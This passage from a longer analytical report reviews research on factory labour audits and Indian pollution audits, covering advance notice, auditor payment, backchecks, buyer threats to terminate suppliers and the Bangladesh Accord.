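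The count also gives every violation the same weight. The company's auditors answered yes or no to a fixed list of indicators, including 28 on health and safety, eight of which concerned toilets. A blocked or locked exit, like the one Abdulrauf Shaikh found at Ali Enterprises, counted as one violation, the same as an unmarked aisle.

Short and colleagues left dormitories and canteens, which not every factory has, out of the total. They also left out the right to organise and bargain collectively, because auditors in different countries interpreted it differently. This was a sensible way to get comparable numbers, but the total cannot be used to tell whether workers were free to form a union.

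Mark Anner's 2012 study *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* suggests that the omission has causes beyond measurement. Anner coded 805 factory audits conducted from 2002 to 2010 by the Fair Labor Association, the monitoring body that grew out of the Apparel Industry Partnership. He argues that programmes under corporate influence concentrate on minimum standards for wages, hours and safety because violations of these embarrass a brand. They pay less attention to the right to organise and strike because independent unions reduce management's control. If he is right, auditors recorded few union violations partly because they were sent to look for other problems.

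### How much more auditors find without notice

Advance notice is harder to study than payment because it can change every term in the formula. A factory manager with three weeks' warning may repair the fire alarm, a real improvement that may last. The manager may also unlock an exit for the day, so V falls, then rises again after the auditor leaves. Or the manager may coach the workers, which lowers d. We can't tell these responses apart from the number of violations in an audit report.

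About 22% of the audits in the first study were unannounced. Auditors recorded only 0.2 more violations on average on these visits than on announced visits to the same factory. If notice made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 15% of the time (p = 0.15). The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1% fewer violations to 7% more, so surprise visits may still uncover more violations.

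When Short and colleagues left out each factory's first audit in the data, the gap grew to about 8% and became statistically significant. They did this because some first audits may have been trial assessments of factories the buyer had not yet hired. The gap may also have grown because factories have to learn what to hide. A manager who has never seen an audit may not know which records cause trouble, and so may gain little from three weeks' warning, but will know by the third audit. The analysis doesn't test this explanation, and the first audit in the data was not necessarily the factory's first ever.

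*Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016), a second study by the same researchers using the same company's audits, also found fewer recorded violations when factories had notice. It looked at factories with at least two audits and took the result of the earlier audit into account. Auditors recorded about 6% fewer violations if the factory had notice of the later one. Together, the two studies suggest a small difference overall and a somewhat larger one, perhaps 6% to 8%, at factories that have been audited before.

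Even 8% seems low given the workers' accounts of factories hiding teenagers and putting out soap only for the audit. Part of the explanation may be that the long checklist includes many items that advance notice doesn't affect. A factory can't build an emergency exit in three weeks, and many of the toilets will be in the same state with or without a warning. A surprise visit also does little to expose records that the factory forged long before.

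An average can also hide a serious discovery. Suppose that making visits unannounced changes nothing on four visits out of five, but on the fifth the auditor finds a room full of 14-year-olds. That adds one violation, on the child labour indicator, and raises the average by 0.2. One extra unmarked aisle in every five visits would raise it by the same amount. A brand would care a great deal about the difference, but it cannot learn from the published averages which kind of violation unannounced visits would uncover.

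### Why factories improved more after announced audits

Buyers want audits to find violations and to get factories to correct them. The second study's results favour announced visits for getting violations corrected.

Hugill and colleagues compared 8,677 pairs of consecutive audits at 4,940 factories. The average number of violations fell from 7.2 in the earlier audit to 5.6 in the later one, an improvement of 22%. They measured each factory's change as ln((later violations + 1) / (earlier violations + 1)), adding one to keep factories with no violations in the data. The average score was −0.22, about what a factory would get by going from nine violations to seven.

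The predicted improvement was 23% after an announced audit and 19% after an unannounced one. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about 0.3 violations per factory. These figures come from the July 2016 draft. The abstract of a 2019 revision, *Code Contingencies* by Short, Toffel and Hugill, doesn't give the percentages but keeps the conclusion that factories improve more when the buyer signals a cooperative approach, especially when the auditors are also highly trained. The *ILR Review* published a version in 2020.

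The researchers attribute the result to trust. A buyer that announces an audit gives the factory a chance to cheat, which shows that the buyer does not expect cheating. The factory responds by making an effort. Brand managers and auditors said in interviews that unannounced visits convey distrust, and that factories sometimes refuse to let the auditors in. In this view, a good audit is partly a consultation, in which the auditor explains what is causing the problem and the manager listens without getting defensive.

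The effect of auditor training supports this. Factories improved more after announced audits if the auditors had more training, but training made almost no difference after unannounced ones. A well-trained auditor has more to teach, and it makes sense that managers would learn more from a visit they had prepared for than from one that felt like a raid.

A much smaller comparison also offers some support. In *Labor Standards and Work Organization in Two Mexican Garment Factories*, Locke and Romis (2009) studied two suppliers that made much the same products for Nike under the same code. Hugill and colleagues cite earlier work by the same pair, who found better compliance at a Nike supplier that had regular face-to-face contact with the company's staff. Managers at a supplier with a more distant relationship saw the standards as hurdles to clear to keep their orders. Such case studies show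 how cooperation might work, but comparing two factories can't show how much of the difference was due to the contact.

The most obvious rival explanation is concealment, and Hugill and colleagues answer one form of it in a footnote. If a factory uses its warning to hide violations from the first auditor, the first count will be too low and the second will have less room to fall. Hiding violations at the first audit would therefore make announced audits look less effective, but they still look more effective than unannounced ones.

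This is a good answer, but it doesn't cover a factory whose managers learn to hide violations between the two audits. An audit gives the manager a list of everything the auditor noticed, which the manager can use to make repairs or to prepare a better deception. The second report will look the same either way. The result on training doesn't distinguish repair from deception, because a skilled auditor who explains exactly how she found the double payroll has also explained how to hide it next time. A relaxed, cooperative visit might also teach managers more than a hostile one about both repairing problems and hiding them.

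In the researchers' model, auditors record about 6% fewer violations when the factory had notice of the audit, and about 4% fewer when it had notice of the previous one. Critics of announced audits would attribute the 6% largely to hiding and tidying up, while the researchers attribute the 4% to learning. Both readings may be right, but the counts include only the violations that auditors wrote down, so they are not evidence that one reduction is more genuine than the other.

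A more ordinary explanation is that buyers who announce their audits are different, since buyers typically decide whether to give notice. A buyer with a long and friendly relationship with a factory may announce its visits, place steady orders and help pay for repairs, and the factory would then improve for reasons unrelated to the announcement. The second study is open to this problem because it compares different factories, whereas the first compared each factory with itself. It adjusts for factors such as industry, year, the buyer's country and the earlier number of violations, but these don't capture how well a particular buyer treats its suppliers. The result is also slightly fragile, because the estimate fell a little and was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level when the researchers left out pairs of audits that were unusually close together or far apart.

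If factories that had notice of the first audit but not the second kept their improvement, staged compliance would be a much less likely explanation. The model adjusts for notice at each audit but doesn't give a separate result for these factories.

### Other influences on improvement

In the second study, improvement was linked much more strongly to the risk of public exposure than to whether audits were announced. Hugill and colleagues measured that risk by combining press freedom with the number of non-governmental organisations per head. A rise of one standard deviation, roughly the step from Vietnam to the Philippines, went with an improvement of about 33% instead of 22%. That difference is nearly three times the gap between announced and unannounced audits. Countries with a freer press differ in many other ways, so press freedom may not explain all of it. But the finding fits real improvement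 better than concealment, since a local journalist may still expose abuses that a factory has hidden from its auditor.

Nike's records suggest that poor working conditions have causes inside the factory. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause, 2007) examines audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries and concludes that monitoring alone had achieved little. Conditions improved considerably more where Nike also helped suppliers to schedule their work better and raise quality and efficiency. *Manage the Suppliers That Could Harm Your Brand* (Short and Toffel, 2021) summarises this study and a later one on lean management, which evens out the workload and involves workers in solving problems. After Nike suppliers adopted lean management, compliance on wages and hours improved, but compliance on health and safety did not change.

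A factory that plans badly will need excessive overtime before every shipment, whether or not an auditor comes. Better planning removes that need, but it doesn't fix a missing fire exit, and the data show no improvement in health and safety. If lean management had only made managers better at presenting their factories to auditors, we would expect health and safety scores to rise too.

In research with Yanhua Bird, Short and Toffel also found that factories with unions improved more after an audit than factories without them, and that factories paying by the piece improved less. Workers on piece rates lose money when they stop for a fire drill or to put on protective equipment. Unions can tell management about hazards and propose ways to reduce them. They may also make it harder for a factory to report improvements it hasn't made, because someone inside can contradict the claim.

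### The case for surprise visits

People now often cite this research in support of unannounced audits, and more confidently than the original numbers justify. Short and Toffel write in 2021 that their research "has shown" that unannounced audits reveal more problems. Harvard Business School's summary of *Manage the Suppliers That Could Harm Your Brand* lists "unannounced" first among the features of the most precise audits. The main estimate behind this claim was a difference of 0.2 violations, which was not statistically significant. Hugill and colleagues also count Toffel, Short and Ouellet's *Codes in Context* as evidence that notice gives factories time to cover up problems, so more than one study supports the claim, but no estimate here suggests that ending notice would greatly change what auditors find.

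Researchers usually treat an audit report that lists more violations as more precise. This assumption is reasonable if auditors miss many violations and invent few, as the investigations suggest, but it also gives a high score to an auditor who writes up every trivial fault. Someone would have to measure the same factory independently to check it.

On these numbers, a brand that wanted fuller reports would gain about as much from paying the auditor itself as from ending advance notice of audits. The effect of who pays is also better established, and it doesn't depend on whether the factory has had audits before. Surprise audits are still worthwhile when a brand fears a grave problem that a factory can hide in an afternoon, such as child labour. When a brand mostly wants a willing factory to fix its wiring, advance notice probably does little harm and may help.

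Short and Toffel similarly recommend unannounced visits for catching violations and announced visits for helping factories improve. But a buyer who relies on announced visits can't know whether the improvement is real. An occasional unannounced visit to a factory whose audit results have been improving would test that, without treating every supplier as a suspect.

The buyer can also test its auditors. Short and Toffel report preliminary evidence, from research with Ashley Palmarozzo, that audits are more accurate when the buyer's own staff conduct them, and also when the buyer hires outside auditors but has its own staff conduct some of the inspections in the same market. Hired auditors who know that the buyer's employees are inspecting factories nearby have a reason to look harder, and the buyer can compare their reports with its own staff's.

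## Experiments that changed auditors' pay and oversight

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared auditors' reports on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat with independent measurements, which the studies of factory audit records could not do. They also changed how auditors were assigned and paid at a randomly chosen group of plants. The audits covered smoke and wastewater instead of labour conditions, but most of the plants were textile factories, and before the change they hired and paid their own auditors.

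### A market for cheap reports

Gujarat has required private environmental audits since 1996. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) traces the system to farmers who sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. (3ie is a non-profit that funds evaluations, including the one in Gujarat.) The state's High Court ordered the most polluting plants to hire auditors. The auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

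The court had anticipated conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical degrees and a certificate, which the regulator renewed every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm could lose its certificate for filing false reports, and a plant could lose its water and electricity for not filing a report.

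None of this worked well. Before the experiment, auditors and plants told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants under the old system later reported paying about 24,000 on average. Taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant cost about 40,000, which means many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

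### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per plant | Negotiable, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
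| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Unannounced backchecks of 20% of readings |

Staff from engineering colleges did the backchecks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not where one would happen. In the first year there was no stated penalty for inaccuracy. In the second, the researchers scored each auditor on the gap between audit and backcheck readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

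Near the end of the second year, the engineers also backchecked a sample of plants under the old rules, where auditors had no warning that this might happen. This made it possible to compare how honestly auditors reported under the two systems.

Under the old rules, 56% of backcheck readings met the legal limit, but about 85% of the auditors' readings did. Auditors therefore falsely reported about 29% of all readings as compliant. Since 44% of readings were actually over the limit, auditors concealed about two-thirds of violations.

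For particulate matter, the dust and droplets in chimney gas, auditors reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself at 73% of plants. Backchecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. An auditor who makes up a reading only needs it to pass, and a reading just under the limit attracts no attention.

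Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation, since plants knew the dates of audits but not of backchecks, and some may have run their filters only for the auditor. But this is unlikely to have put nearly three-quarters of readings in one narrow band, and it doesn't explain how an auditor could afford the measurements. Plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates, so advance notice cannot account for the difference between the groups.

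The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some auditors still understated pollution. For particulate matter, 39% of auditors' readings under the new rules fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks.

### The same firm under both sets of rules

A tendency for more honest firms to join the new scheme doesn't explain why the reports improved. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so the researchers could compare each firm's reports under the two. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules, which is larger than the 15-point difference across all firms.

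The comparison also counts against some other explanations. If auditors had become more honest because they were better off or knew researchers were studying them, the same firms should have improved everywhere.

When the researchers compared each audit reading with its own backcheck and looked only within firms, the improvement was somewhat smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12), though that estimate used far fewer readings. Firms could also employ several teams, so a firm may have sent its most careful one to the plants where a backcheck was possible. Even then, the firm would already have had careful auditors and used them only where accuracy was rewarded.

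Factory audit schemes try to guarantee quality partly through auditors' qualifications. SA8000 relies on accrediting the firms that certify factories, and many brands require their auditors to have certain training. In the Gujarat experiment, every auditor already had a certificate from the regulator, and the old rules already forced firms to rotate. Yet the same firms filed false readings for plants that paid them and much more accurate ones for plants that did not.

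### Which change did the work

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual parts, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. The researchers had 473 plants, too few to test each part separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better audits. One who faces backchecks but still depends on plants for work has a reason to stay lenient. An auditor who is assigned at random but paid 15,000 rupees still can't afford to take the samples.

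The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling through the first year, then jumped when the bonus started. The researchers take this as evidence that the bonus had its own effect. It may well have, but at the same time auditors were shown how their first-year readings scored and the researchers drew new assignments, and either could have contributed to the jump.

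There is also tentative evidence that backchecks work. Late in the experiment, firms that had just been backchecked at one plant reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised someone might check those too.

The Gujarat result doesn't conflict with the 8% difference that Short and colleagues found when suppliers paid for factory audits, because the Gujarat experiment changed more than who paid. Plants also could no longer choose their auditors, the fee nearly doubled and engineers checked the auditors' work.

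### Pollution fell at the worst plants

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the other group. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

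The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and had started far above the limits. For biochemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre. Plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. A cut of 0.21 standard deviations would take an average plant to about 148, still nearly five times the limit.

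The size of the effect depends partly on a few plants under the old rules that had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They argue that these extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the worst plants responded. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Once the auditors' reports became accurate, a very dirty plant had much more to fear than a slightly dirty one. Better auditing is unlikely to change much where nobody acts on the reports, and it can't help where no report is filed. About 30% of the plants under the new rules filed none in each year. Some had closed or were disputing that the rules applied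 to them, but others took the risk of not filing.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They also warn that the results might fade if backcheckers began to collude with auditors, which would probably not show up in a two-year experiment.

### Twice as many inspections

The same group ran a second experiment at the same time, on visits by the regulator's own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report that doubling the inspection rate at a random set of plants raised compliance only slightly.

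The researchers blame the way they allocated the extra visits, which was also random. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it thought dirtiest ten times. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators, the plants most at risk of a serious penalty, than the regulator's own. In the researchers' simulation, which took its key numbers from the experiment, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. The regulator's choices were still far from ideal, because it knew little about how much each plant polluted.

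Assigning auditors at random is useful because it stops a plant from picking a lenient one. Choosing which plants to inspect at random wastes inspections, since inspectors can't focus on the plants most likely to have problems. A brand that doubled its audits at every supplier would probably be disappointed, and would do better to send the extra auditors to factories it had reason to suspect.

Other evidence also suggests that penalties matter more than inspections. In a non-experimental study of water pollution fines, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that statewide violations fell by about two-thirds in the year after a fine. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant. An additional fine raised compliance substantially more than an additional inspection did.

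J-PAL also describes a later trial in Surat that put a price on pollution even when it was not extreme. All 344 factories in the trial had devices that sent live emissions readings to the regulator, and half joined a market in which plants trade permits to pollute. Emissions from that half fell by 20% to 30% relative to the others. Since both groups had the devices, the difference came from the market rather than from continuous monitoring, although such a market needs reliable readings to work.

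### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted part of the new audit system. The regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and on-site backchecks in 2012, and the High Court consented three years later. Plants pay a fixed price, and since 2015 software has assigned their auditors so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom.

The backchecks had not started by 2019. 3ie found that officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending engineers to repeat the measurements. A former official said the regulator had taken up "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable". 3ie suspects the cause was a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

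The missing part may be the important one, because a plant that can't choose its auditor can still bribe the one it gets. The researchers had warned that side payments could undermine higher fees if nobody checked the auditors' work. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports a new measurement of audit accuracy, so the statewide reform is evidence that a regulator can assign auditors at random, but not that random assignment is enough to make audits accurate.

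Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the Gujarat system but made no changes and continued to let plants certify their own compliance. They had no existing auditors to assign and no court order to support a change.

India has since written random assignment into national rules, in force since 29 August 2025. According to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, a government-designated agency registers auditors and monitors their performance. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, with written reasons. That is weaker than a backcheck, since the officer may also be mistaken or compromised. The rules don't require anyone to publish the audits. The environment minister described the process as complete in June 2026, according to ANI's *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026), but it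 is too early to know whether the audit reports are accurate.

### Backchecks and payment pools for factory codes

Pollution is unusually easy to backcheck. An engineer can return to the same pipe with the same instrument, and the reading doesn't depend on testimony from workers who might fear losing their jobs. Readings change from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little, but that variation can't easily explain hundreds of mismatches in the same direction.

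Harassment is much harder to verify with a second audit. The evidence is mostly what people remember, and those people have reasons to keep quiet. A second interviewer may hear the same coached denials as the first, in which case the two reports would agree and the first auditor would earn a bonus for accuracy. If a worker speaks up only the second time, the first auditor may still have done an honest job, because the worker may have trusted the second interviewer more. A repeat visit can also help managers work out who talked.

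A second auditor can only partly check for forced overtime. Hours leave traces in time sheets and production logs, which the second auditor can reread. But a factory with two sets of books will show both auditors the same false set, and time sheets don't record whether a worker was free to refuse.

Such a backcheck catches an auditor who lies or skips the work, but not a factory that deceives both the auditor and the backchecker, unless the backchecker gets the information another way, such as by meeting workers away from the factory, as Transparentem did. Brands could easily backcheck fire exits, machine guards and the minimum wage. But if they tied auditors' pay to those items alone, auditors would have a reason to neglect everything else. Many tests of AI models are more like pollution measurements, because a second team can rerun them on the same version of a model.

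The Gujarat experiment paid auditors from a central pool of money raised for the study, so it did not test whether plants would pay into one. The regulator could later impose a fixed fee because the law already required audits. Factory codes lack that legal backing. A group of brands could require factories to pay into a pool as a condition of orders, but the group would need to include enough of a factory's customers that the factory couldn't rely on an audit from elsewhere. A pool for auditors of AI developers would also need someone who could make the developers pay.

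### Safety committees in Bangladesh

Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, tested a way of enforcing labour rules that involves people inside the factory. After the Rana Plaza collapse, 29 multinational retailers and clothing companies, including Walmart, Gap and Target, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its work included enforcing a 2013 legal requirement that factories have safety committees of workers and managers. The International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards* describes the six-month programme the Alliance used for this.

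Boudreau (2020), in *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, randomly chose 41 of 84 garment factories for enforcement. These factories complied better with the law and did better on measures of physical safety and safety awareness. The published version, Boudreau (2024), found no negative effects on wages, employment or labour productivity. This answers a common objection from suppliers, at least for a requirement as cheap as a committee.

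The experiment shows that pressure from buyers can improve conditions, which the audit records could not establish. It did not compare committees with audits, so it doesn't show that committees work better. The buyers also acted together, and a single brand would have less influence over a factory.

Labour experiments also have a measurement problem that the Gujarat engineers largely avoided. Boudreau (2024) explains in a supplement that false answers bias the result if enforcement changes how truthfully people report. A factory under pressure from its buyers has more reason to keep tidy committee minutes, whether or not the committee met. The improvement in physical safety is more reassuring because it is harder to fake than paperwork.

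The gains were largest in better-managed factories. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. This fits Nike's experience that suppliers improved more when they also got help with planning and quality. A buyer that puts more pressure on a badly run factory without offering such help may make its workers less satisfied without making them safer.

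## What happened to factories after a failed audit

A failed audit has little effect on a factory unless the buyer reduces its orders or stops buying. Two research teams have compared factories' audit results with their later orders, and found different results.

### Orders after good and bad audits

*Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, 2019) matched audit results with all 6,403 purchase orders that a North American sportswear company, given the pseudonym Active, placed between January 2012 and June 2015. Active bought from about 70 factories at a time and had a good reputation for labour standards. Its staff followed up audits with visits, emails and calls, and by the end of the study they considered about two-thirds of the 1,940 recorded violations corrected.

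The researchers compared each factory with itself over time and adjusted for seasonal changes that affected all factories. When a factory moved from the half of the supply chain with fewer violations to the half with more, its orders in the following season were about $243,000 higher (95% confidence interval $21,000 to $465,000), the opposite of what we would expect if Active rewarded compliance. The difference is large compared with the average factory's orders of roughly $400,000 a season, but the estimate is very imprecise. Adjusting for prices and late deliveries hardly changed it. In some versions of the model the difference was not statistically significant, but no version showed factories gaining orders by reducing violations.

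Active's buyers were probably not seeking out violations. A factory that is getting busier may break more working-hours rules just before its orders rise, which would produce the same pattern. But the data show no sign that factories gained orders by complying.

In spring 2012, one clothing factory had 13 violations and received orders worth $2.1 million. Active's compliance staff worked with its managers for two years, and by mid-2014 the factory had corrected every violation from the previous audit. That season it received its smallest order, $1.5 million. In October 2014 auditors found 12 new violations, including falsified records of working hours, and over the next three months Active ordered another $2.3 million of clothes. Most of these were not due until the following summer, so Active could have waited for the factory to fix the violations before ordering. The factory improved again,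 but Active then dropped it for poor quality and late deliveries and moved its products to a factory with seven open violations.

Active did stop ordering from another factory over labour conditions, but only after a long time. The factory had 17 unresolved violations in late 2012 and 21 a year later, while its seasonal orders grew from $468,000 to $616,000. When Active asked the manager to keep records of how he disciplined workers, he replied, "I will not do this." Active cut the factory's orders and left in 2014, then paid the same or slightly more for the products elsewhere.

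Active was more likely to drop factories with many violations. Ten of the 13 factories that stopped receiving orders were in the half with more violations. But some of these factories may also have delivered late or made poor goods, and Active recorded labour conditions as the reason for only one in five terminations.

Amengual and colleagues call this pattern a "missing middle". Active constantly tried to persuade factories to improve and occasionally dropped them, but it used no penalties in between. Its managers said that they made most products in only one factory and that moving a product could take months of sampling. Factories also set minimum order sizes, which a medium-sized buyer struggled to meet. Purchasing staff therefore treated compliance as a pass-or-fail matter that the compliance team had already decided, and key compliance managers did not attend the meetings that divided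 up the orders. An AI developer has less excuse for lacking intermediate penalties, since it can slow or limit a customer's access without having to find a replacement.

*Does Compliance Pay?*, by Distelhorst and Locke, found a small reward for compliance. The data came from a sourcing agent, a company that connects retailers with factories and audits the factories on the retailers' behalf. The agent graded factories from A to D, with A and B counted as compliant. In 2012, compliant factories received 64% more orders by value than the others, but they were also larger and delivered more punctually. When the researchers compared each of 2,447 factories with itself between 2009 and 2012, becoming compliant was associated with an increase in orders of only about 4% (95% confidence interval 1% to 7%), or $110,000 a year.

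The effect was statistically significant only for clothing. Distelhorst and Locke suggest that decades of anti-sweatshop campaigns made clothing retailers more careful about whom they buy from. This explanation fits the result but is hard to prove, because clothing differs from toys and cookware in many other ways.

How much a factory gains from the 4% depends on whether it sells more goods or charges higher prices. With a profit margin of 2%, a factory that sells 4% more goods at the old price gains less than a tenth of one percent of its sales, before paying for any improvements. If it sells the same goods at a 4% higher price, its margin roughly triples. The agent's records don't show which happened, and they leave out orders from the factory's other customers, which may have fallen. The reward was too weak to bring most factories into compliance, since only 21% were compliant in 2012.

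### How purchasing undermines compliance

A buyer can also cause the violations that its auditors then record. Suppose a factory plans four weeks of sewing at 48 hours a week, but loses a week because the buyer changes the design late and keeps the same delivery date. Each worker then has to do 192 hours of work in three weeks, or 64 hours a week, which is above the limit of 60 in most codes. The manager can break the code, pay for air freight, or subcontract to a factory that the buyer has never audited. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) cites earlier research reporting that Nike concluded its own purchasing practices had led to overtime violations.

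Low prices affect compliance more slowly. The factory whose manager refused to keep disciplinary records had also failed to pay overtime premiums, and during the same period it gave Active price cuts of 3% and then 6% on some products. Nobody has shown that the discounts caused the underpayment, but a factory with a 2% margin has to make up the lost revenue elsewhere.

Short-term contracts make it harder for factories to pay for improvements. *Negotiating the ethical terrain in global value chains* describes Bangladeshi suppliers who sell repeatedly to the same buyers, but one order at a time. A sprinkler system takes years to pay for, and the average relationship between a buyer and a Bangladeshi clothing supplier lasted two years in research that Amengual and Distelhorst cite.

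*Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (Riles, 2021) reviews a book by Sarosh Kuruvilla, who led the Cornell research on falsified audits. Kuruvilla found that the compliance departments that write the codes tend to be short of money, separate from the sourcing department and unable to influence its decisions. He recommends merging the two departments. That would help only if the merged department judged its buyers on working conditions as well as price, because otherwise the compliance staff would be outnumbered.

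### What changed when Gap threatened to leave

Until mid-2016, a factory that failed the clothing retailer Gap's annual audit got more attention and technical help from Gap's compliance staff, and almost never lost its orders. After that, it still got the help, but Gap's sourcing managers, who controlled the orders, also warned it that Gap might stop buying. Failing factories usually got a second chance, but Gap did act on its warnings. Terminations rose markedly in 2017 and 2018, especially among factories that had failed twice in a row.

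Amengual and Distelhorst studied the effect of a failing grade before and after this change, using audits of 1,366 factories in 33 countries. They compared factories just below the pass mark with factories just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. Factories this close to the mark are much alike except for the grade, while comparing all failing factories with all passing ones would be misleading because those that fail are worse. Managers could hardly aim for the pass mark, because the score combined more than 700 kinds of violation and even the auditors learned it only when they returned to the office.

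The table shows how many points a failing grade added to the factory's next audit score, with 95% confidence intervals. "Longer" and "shorter" relationships are those above and below the median length, which was 4.5 years in the first period and 6 years in the second.

| Audits compared | Help only, 2010–2014 | Help and threats, 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All audits | −1.2 (−4.0 to 1.6) | +11.6 (2.8 to 20.4) |
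| Independent audits only | −4.3 (−14.8 to 6.2) | +29.3 (5.5 to 53.1) |
| Longer relationships | −1.6 (−5.0 to 1.8) | +25.9 (9.6 to 42.3) |
| Shorter relationships | −0.4 (−4.2 to 3.5) | +3.8 (−10.8 to 18.4) |

Without the threat, failing an audit made no measurable difference. With the threat, a factory that had just failed was 22 percentage points more likely to pass the next audit than one that had just passed. The published version, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025), adds that suppliers responded most when they faced strong competition for Gap's orders.

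As with other audit scores, part of the improvement could come from factories hiding violations better, but the independent audits make that less likely. Better Work, a programme of the International Labour Organization and the World Bank Group, carried out these audits without notice, and its auditors generally did not know how Gap graded the factories. They also recorded a large improvement, although that estimate rests on only 38 audits.

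The comparison between the two periods is less certain than the result within each. Gap changed its scoring system in 2015, and for the 18 months when it used the new scores without threats, the estimate is too imprecise to be useful (−2.2, with an interval from −19.6 to 15.1). Other things may also have changed at Gap by 2016, though the result held when the researchers checked for several of them, including the reforms in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza collapse. Gap is also an unusually powerful customer that often buys more than a third of a factory's output, and a factory might ignore the same threat from a brand that buys 3%.

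Hugill and colleagues found that factories improved more when buyers took a cooperative approach, but they measured cooperation by whether the buyer announced its audits. That is weak evidence of whether a buyer would ever leave a factory, so their finding may not conflict with these results. Gap kept helping its factories after 2016, so its experience supports combining help with threats but doesn't show that threats alone would have worked.

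When a buyer carries out its threat to leave, it loses its influence over the factory, and the workers who suffered the violations may lose their jobs. Neither audits nor order books record these effects. Amengual and colleagues also cite cases from Indonesia in which factories allowed their workers to form unions, lost their foreign customers and closed.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Gap acted alone, so a factory that lost its orders could look for a less demanding customer. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh made that much harder. Brands and unions signed it in May 2013, three weeks after the Rana Plaza factory collapse, and it differed from an ordinary code of conduct at nearly every step.

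The Accord was a binding contract between the brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 150 brands and retailers joined, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*. In February 2014, engineers who worked for the Accord, not for a factory or a single brand, began checking buildings for structural, electrical and fire safety, which ordinary social audits had covered badly or not at all. They planned to inspect 1,800 factories. The Accord published the findings online with photographs of the hazards.

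Each factory then had to make repairs by fixed deadlines. The brands had to hold their suppliers to those deadlines and agree to prices or other terms that made the repairs affordable. If a building had to close for the work, the workers were still entitled to pay. A factory that still refused to cooperate after warnings lost the business of every brand in the Accord at once. If a brand failed to do its part, the unions could take it to arbitration, a private alternative to court with binding decisions.

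Inspectors identified 80,000 hazards, and 32 factories closed as unsafe, according to *The Current Health and Wellbeing of the Survivors of the Rana Plaza*. By the Accord's own count, factories had repaired more than 80% of the hazards from the first inspections by 2018, when the original agreement ended. This figure is more trustworthy than a falling count of labour violations because a second visit can easily confirm that a fire door exists. But it has no control group, and it doesn't cover wages or jobs. Boudreau's experiment on safety committees had a control group, but it tested the programme of the rival Alliance, which Gap and Walmart chose over the Accord.

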